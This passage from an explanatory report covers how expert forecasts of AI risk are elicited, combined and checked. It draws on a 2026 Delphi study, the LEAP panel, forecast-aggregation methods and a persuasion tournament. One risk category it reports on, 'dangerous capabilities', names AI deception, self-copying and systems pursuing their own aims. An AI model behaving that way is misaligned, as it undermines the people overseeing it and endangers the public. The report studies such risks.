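3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for instance by taking the average.

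The organisers do not ask the group to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to look for emerging issues in biology, explains that peer pressure could otherwise distort individual judgements. Not requiring agreement helps governments, because any disagreement that remains after the discussion is probably real.

When the answer is a quantity, the protocol asks for it in four parts:

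- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best estimate?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range, so the extremes come first. The fourth part is there because "plausible" means different things to different people. Suppose an expert must estimate American losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. She answers $40 billion, $110 billion and $70 billion, with 60% confidence in the range. To compare her range with those of her colleagues, the analysts convert them all to the same confidence, say 80%, by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60:

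lower end: 70 − (70 − 40) × 80/60 = 30

upper end: 70 + (110 − 70) × 80/60 = 123.

Her range becomes $30 billion to $123 billion. A colleague who gave the same three figures with 90% confidence would get a narrower range, $43 billion to $106 billion. For the probability of a single event, the protocol usually leaves out the fourth part, because the event will either happen or not, and nobody will ever observe a "true" probability to compare with the estimate.

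*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this protocol to AI to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It divides the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate how these quantities change when an AI system reaches a given score on a test. A computer then draws many random combinations from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage. The condition is much more precise than "rapid progress" because it is a test result that a regulator can look up.

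Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. The method also relies on good estimates for every step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts, and that simpler models often treat linked steps as independent. A more detailed model is therefore not always more accurate.

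### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study published in June 2026, followed similar steps but in writing, with no live discussion. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

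The researchers asked about 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

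MIT FutureTech, a research group that took part in the study, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
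| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from AI abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity across all levels.

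| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

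The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. The interval for false information includes 10%, which the researchers call a reference level for comparison. They warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that level, so the count of "eighteen of 24" is less exact than it sounds.

Even with mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Besides the three in the table, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. Some of the highest risks fell the most. The researchers could not tell whether experts thought these risks easier to reduce or whether high figures had further to fall. They also kept the description of the mitigations short, so experts may have imagined different policies. The study therefore shows that experts expect sensible measures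 to help a good deal, but a minister can't use it to decide which measures to adopt.

The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), described the condition slightly differently, introducing the 18 risks with the words "if no action is taken to reduce risk". The experts had instead assessed the risks under business as usual, in which existing efforts to reduce risk continue.

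The biggest difficulty is what counts as catastrophic. Experts had to rate each outcome by the highest level that any of its harms reached, so a loss of $100 billion counted even if nobody died. The matching threshold for deaths was one million. That equates a death with $100,000, far less than regulators in rich countries usually count for a life, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

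The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Its members specialise in AI risk, some had put themselves forward, and each rated risks in their own field, where concern may be greatest. They also have no measured record as forecasters. They disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level. The format may have raised the figures too, since a respondent with no opinion who spread the points evenly would have given that level 20.

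### The panel that asks about slow and rapid progress

The scenarios in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) differ in how far AI advances by 2030, whereas the Delphi study's differ in what organisations and governments do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed them regularly since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years.

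Each LEAP question has rules for judging its outcome, and the institute ties part of the participants' pay to their accuracy. Some questions from earlier waves fell due at the end of 2025, so people can already check part of the panel's record. Fewer than one in ten of the experts on the institute's lists took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the lists, and their main conclusions did not change. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the institute can observe, such as a person's field, so it would not correct for a hidden difference in how worried participants and non-participants are.

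In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues gave more concrete examples for scenarios with the same names. In their slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In their rapid one, it outperforms all freelance software engineers and compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical obstacles might delay its use. How likely the rapid scenario is is a separate question. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded its account of the panel's answer to that question after criticism.

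The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risks. It defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits. The table shows the median expert forecasts from both waves, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

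| Outcome | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | – | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | – | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
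| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the first three rows as a roughly five-fold increase in risk. That fits 2050 (5% against 1%) and 2100 (10% against 2%), but the increase for 2030 is more than twelve-fold (1% against 0.08%). The gap in percentage points is smallest in 2030, at 0.92, and grows to 4 by 2050 and 8 by 2100. A minister could draw opposite conclusions about urgency from the ratio and the difference, so a report should print both probabilities.

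The scenarios also stop in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100. Progress that is slow until 2030 may still be very fast in 2035, and experts presumably allowed for that in their answers. The 2% for 2100 is therefore not an estimate of the risk in a century of slow progress.

Experts in the same wave also compared AI with other dangers. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some experts gave AI a large share because they thought it would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others regarded the main alternatives as separate from AI. For a government that already budgets for pandemics and nuclear war, this comparison may be more useful than the 10% figure alone.

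Assuming rapid AI progress, experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The expected benefits were large but uneven. With rapid progress, the experts' median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 5% in advanced economies, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and close to 6% in emerging and developing economies, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some participants feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of their usual route to development. Forecasts for rich countries varied considerably by profession. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI professionals expected American growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s under rapid progress, almost two percentage points more than economists did.

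Many participants also doubted that new treatments would do much for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, since people die of these diseases mainly because of poverty and weak health systems. Hardly anyone expected people to feel much better about their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6 whatever the pace of AI progress. Participants pointed out that neither the financial crisis of 2008 nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the figure much.

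The estimates are not enough to show whether the harms of rapid progress outweigh its benefits. Rapid progress is associated with an extra 4 percentage points of catastrophic risk by 2050. With at least 800 million deaths in a catastrophe, that is an expected loss of at least 32 million lives. The three diseases would kill 1.15 million fewer people a year by 2050, which would total 23 million lives saved even if the full reduction began in 2030. The expected loss is larger, but this comparison leaves out longer life expectancy, and an extra ten years of life for hundreds of millions of people could reverse the result. It also treats medians as averages and assumes that steady gains can offset a small chance of an irreversible disaster.

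### Adding up the risks

An average of 10% for each of 18 risks raises the question of how likely it is that at least one of them will lead to catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 1 − 0.15 = 85%.

Combining the higher published figures for the five most severe risks would give a probability of about 91% that at least one catastrophe happens by 2030. Very few experts can have meant that a catastrophe was almost certain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against reading the figures this way, because the researchers did not ask for the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

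The sum is wrong partly because the categories overlap. If AI helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the event could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". An AI race or a failure of governance would do much of its damage through other risks on the list. If every catastrophe fell under the largest category, the combined probability would be 21.5%. The published averages are therefore compatible with any combined probability from 21.5% to near certainty.

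Separate events can also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be hard to control, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that otherwise there is no danger. Each risk still has an overall probability of 10%. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁸) = 49%.

A loose threshold doesn't affect this arithmetic, but it means the 85% would be the chance of an outcome such as a loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy, and not necessarily of mass death. Cybercrime shows how low the financial threshold is. On the LEAP experts' median forecasts, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will be $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that rate, they would total more than $100 billion before 2030. AI will not be responsible for all of these losses, but the Delphi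 question did not require the loss to come from a single event, and some experts may have added up several years.

The Delphi study gives 21.5% for one risk by 2030, while the LEAP experts give at most 1% for AI as a whole. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between these figures does not show that either is wrong.

| | Delphi study | LEAP, ninth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the scenarios | What organisations and governments do about the risks | How far AI advances by 2030 |
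| Definition of catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Source of harm | Each of 24 risks separately | AI as a whole |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |
| Respondents | Specialists in AI risk, each on their own field | Experts in computing, economics, industry and policy |

The choice of threshold alone can greatly change experts' estimates. The LEAP experts gave a median probability of 62% that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their median for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year was at most 5%. The same people gave both estimates in the same survey, so their temperament cannot explain the gap.

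The choice of average also affects the comparison. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic harm, so their median could be well below the published mean. No simple conversion can correct for all these differences, so researchers would have to ask both groups the same question to compare them properly.

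### Why the difference is not the effect of a policy

The LEAP experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. The two scenarios may differ in more than the pace of AI, so a government that slowed AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by 8 percentage points.

Suppose, for example, that oversight of AI is equally likely to be lax or strict. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with lax oversight and 2% with strict oversight, and the pace of progress makes no difference to it. But progress is rapid in 90% of the lax worlds and in only 10% of the strict ones. Someone who knows only that progress is rapid should then conclude that oversight is probably lax:

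P(catastrophe | rapid) = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

P(catastrophe | slow) = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

The difference is 6.4 percentage points, although in this example slowing AI down would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | do(rapid)) for the probability of catastrophe if someone imposed rapid progress from outside and left oversight as it was. Here it is 6%, the same as if someone imposed slow progress. Oversight is a confounder, a common cause of both the pace and the harm.

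Accurate forecasters can still misjudge the effects of an action. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested computer models that predict shop sales from prices. On real retail data, the most accurate models often got the direction of the price effect wrong. For instance, if a shop raises its prices when demand is high, high prices coincide with high sales, so a model can predict sales well without learning that higher prices put customers off. An expert with an excellent forecasting record might likewise be a poor guide to what a policy would do.

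Some of the gap between the LEAP forecasts probably reflects the effect of faster progress itself. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore says that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, but the survey cannot show how much of the gap is due to speed.

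The reason for slow progress also matters. Progress might be slow because the technology reaches a limit, because governments agree on a pause, or because one country stops while its rivals carry on. These cases could differ greatly in risk, and the forecast for slow progress combines them in whatever proportions each expert had in mind. If most experts were thinking of a technical limit, a government can learn little from their 2% about the risk under a pause.

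A government that wants to know the effect of a policy should ask experts about that specific policy. Karger and colleagues came closer to this when they asked respondents how each of six measures would change growth and employment, both in general and if AI progress was rapid. A government could likewise ask how likely a catastrophe would be by 2035 if the government required independent testing of the most capable AI systems from 2028 and nothing else changed at first, and how likely it would be without the requirement. Experts may still answer badly, because they have to imagine how companies and other countries would react, but they would at least be answering the question that the minister has to decide.

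## Combining answers and checking them against events

Suppose five experts put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. An analyst who has to give a minister one number could correctly calculate it as 17.2% (the mean), 5% (the median) or 4.4% (the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability).

### Mean, median and log-odds

The mean adds the five answers and divides by five:

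(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 17.2%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The third method averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the five, and turns the result back into a probability:

(−6.91 − 4.60 − 2.94 − 1.39 + 0.41) / 5 = −3.09

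e^(−3.09) = 0.046, and 0.046 / 1.046 = 4.4%.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each method is sensitive to.

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| The lowest is one in a million instead of 0.1% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| The highest is 99% instead of 60% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| The middle one is 2% instead of 5% | 16.6% | 2% | 3.6% |

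The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the 17.2 percentage points, while whether the most optimistic expert meant one in a thousand or one in a million makes no visible difference. This dependence is reasonable if each expert has a different theory of how AI will develop, one of them is right, and nobody can tell which. But it is misleading if the highest answer came from someone who misread the question.

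The median is less affected by such errors, but it can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. Two of the five experts could say 99% and the median would still be 5%. When people divide 100% among several outcomes, the medians may not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues use means for such questions in their expert panel, LEAP.

The log-odds average gives great weight to anyone who is nearly certain. A single answer of 0% would make the combined figure zero, whatever the other four experts thought. Some people in large surveys do enter 0%, perhaps often as shorthand for "very unlikely". The analyst then has to replace the zeros with an arbitrary small number, and the choice of that number can determine the result.

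None of the three methods works well when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each then learns something different that reduces the odds to one to four, or 20%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the reductions and get odds of one to sixteen, or about 6%, but any average of the two experts' estimates is still 20%. Karger and colleagues mention a related result by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters produces a forecast that is not well calibrated.

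### Cooke's method

The methods so far treat all experts alike. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight them by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

1. For each test question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the low one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one, and should be equally likely to fall on either side of the middle one.
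2. The analyst counts how often the true values fell into each of the four intervals. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them there. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The product of the two scores is the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight at all.
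5. The combined forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' forecasts on the question that matters.

Calibration dominates the result. Suppose there are 20 test questions and one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1. That expert's calibration score is 0.62. An overconfident colleague, whose ranges are too narrow, has counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and a score of 0.00014, over 4,000 times lower. Narrow ranges can't make up for that difference, so the colleague would have practically no influence, however eminent.

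Weights based on test questions are useful only to the extent that those questions resemble the real one. An analyst can easily write test questions about AI benchmarks, but has no past AI catastrophes to ask about. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on automated forecasting, notes that even subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, and that exceptional skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another. Weights from benchmark questions could therefore make a forecast of catastrophe seem more reliable than the evidence justifies.

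### Showing all the answers

A plot with one point per expert avoids having to choose a method for combining the answers. In the example, the minister would see that the answers differ by a factor of 600 and that no expert gave 17.2%.

The minister could also compare each expert's estimate with a threshold for action. If a safeguard is worth its cost when the risk exceeds 3%, three of the five estimates justify it. If the safeguard is more expensive and the threshold is 10%, two still do. In the second case, the mean would justify the safeguard but the median would not, and neither would show how the experts are divided.

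Plotting the answers on an ordinary scale from 0% to 100% makes the three lowest look almost the same, while a logarithmic scale separates them but makes 20% and 60% look close. Printing the numbers next to the points solves this for a small group. For a large one, the quartiles are a reasonable minimum to report. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Murphy and colleagues also report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%, which makes the 60% look much less like a consensus.

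### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

When experts forecast a quantity such as economic growth, they can disagree with one another, and each can also be unsure. The law of total variance separates the two. Imagine choosing an expert at random and then drawing an outcome Y from that expert's forecast. The total variance of Y is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | expert)] + Var(E[Y | expert]).

The first term is the average of the experts' own uncertainty. The second measures how far apart their expectations are.

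The formula also works for the five experts above. Let Y be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. If an expert gives the catastrophe a probability p, the variance of Y under that forecast is p(1 − p), which averages 0.092 over the five experts. The variance of their five probabilities is 0.051. The total variance is 0.143, of which 64% comes from the uncertainty in the experts' own forecasts and 36% from disagreement between them.

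Across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in answers to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within experts. A government can try to reduce the disagreement by finding out why the experts differ, but the experts would still be uncertain even if they agreed.

### What economists are unsure of and what they dispute

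In their March 2026 study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues separated the pace of AI progress from its consequences. They invited 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region.

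The economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress up to 2030 would be moderate or rapid, yet their median forecast for annual growth was only 2.5%. Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical data shown in the survey may have kept forecasts close to past values.

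The economists expected faster growth if AI progressed rapidly, but they were also less certain about it. In that scenario, the median economist's 10th-to-90th percentile range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would have or be looking for a job in 2050, compared with 62% at present. A minister who read only the median of 55% would not learn of this possibility. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by then, up from 71% in 2023. They forecast an unemployment rate of only 6%, because people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed.

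The next table shows how the variance in the economists' forecasts breaks down.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
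| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On these figures, knowing how fast AI will progress would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth forecasts. This estimate is the basis for the conclusion that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for the future overall, so Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, their difference appears in the table as a dispute about outcomes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have imagined different machines when they read the description of rapid progress. On some questions, they had to leave out up to a fifth of the economists' forecasts because the overall range was too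 narrow to fit with the range for rapid progress. These problems are unlikely to reverse a ratio of 16.1 to 0.3, but the figures are not reliable to one decimal place.

The policy questions show that groups with similar forecasts can still disagree about policy. The public's forecasts for growth and employment were close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of economists. Yet the economists expected this policy to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five. Their favourite was retraining for displaced workers, which 72% supported although they expected it to add only 0.1 percentage points to growth. They thought a publicly funded "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI would add the most to growth, but fewer of them, 56%, supported it. Evidently people were judging costs, fairness and the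 proper role of the state as well as the effects they had forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If experts disagree because they know different things, discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or related subjects.

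*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the forecasting exercise. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

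The median specialist ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that few people, even among the most active, had changed their minds.

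Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who weighed evidence impartially should have moved towards one another after four months of debate. The participants' continued disagreement is easier to understand if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried others were.

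The format may have been partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

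A smaller study suggests that better conversation would not have been enough. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would change their minds the most and that events would answer by 2030. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Part of the dispute was therefore about when serious harm would come and what form it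 would take.

### How accurate the tournament forecasts were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by September 2025. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

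The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about all new technology. Specialists forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

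Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did worse than a simple forecast of no change or of a continued trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such simple forecasts. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend forecast. An assessment that reports expert forecasts should print the trend forecast beside them.

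Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier project by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared forecasts of benchmark scores with results from 2021 to 2023. Both AI specialists and superforecasters expected too little progress at first. By the second year the specialists' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' remained too low, so a good record in forecasting geopolitics is evidently not enough to forecast AI capabilities well.

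### The expert panel and the events of 2026

Some of LEAP's forecasts can now be checked against events too. The table compares several forecasts from the panel and the other studies with what has happened since.

| Outcome | When asked | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | August–September 2025 | 20% | Solutions to two problems in September and November 2026, which the prize-giver cannot yet recognise |
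| Best score on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 | 2022 | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 |
| Annual growth in US labour productivity, 2025–2029 | October 2025–February 2026 | 2.0% | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

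The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Only one had a recognised solution when LEAP asked experts about them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median probabilities of success as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% for 2030.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians using AI solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

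The 20% forecast may still score well because of how the question is resolved. In an interview with Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Recognition therefore can't come before September 2028, and the one earlier solution took more than seven years to be recognized. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

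His 2% will almost certainly score very well. But it would have badly misled a minister who read it as the chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2027, since AI did so in 2026. The experts' 10% for the same year was too high under the rules but too low as a forecast of what AI could do. Only some of them had read the rules closely, so their median combines answers to two different questions. The date of the solution matters more to a government than the date of the prize, so anyone writing a question for policymakers should ask about it directly.

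The website Metaculus asked a different version of the question in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). This version requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, but has no two-year wait. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance before 2030 and a median date of December 2035. That date is also rather late given what happened, although people could disagree about how much human help the independence requirement allows.

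One company head did better than the panel on this question. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. LEAP's more optimistic experts treated his statement as strong evidence, while the others mostly ignored or dismissed it. A rival company solved the problem 20 months after he spoke. This is a reason to check laboratory heads' specific claims instead of discounting them all as marketing, though one good forecast does not show that they are reliable in general.

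The programming forecast failed even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts expected the best score to reach 33% only at the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than the jump in the score suggests.

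The forecast of task length comes from LEAP's eighth wave. It uses the stricter version of METR's measure of the longest software task AI can complete, which requires AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. That measure stood at 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'. Companies have released considerably stronger models since then, so the experts' forecast was very probably too low.

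Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate so far. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported productivity growth close to what the economists expected. If this pattern lasts, the economists may be right that capabilities can advance quickly while the economy responds slowly.

### How forecasters have changed their minds

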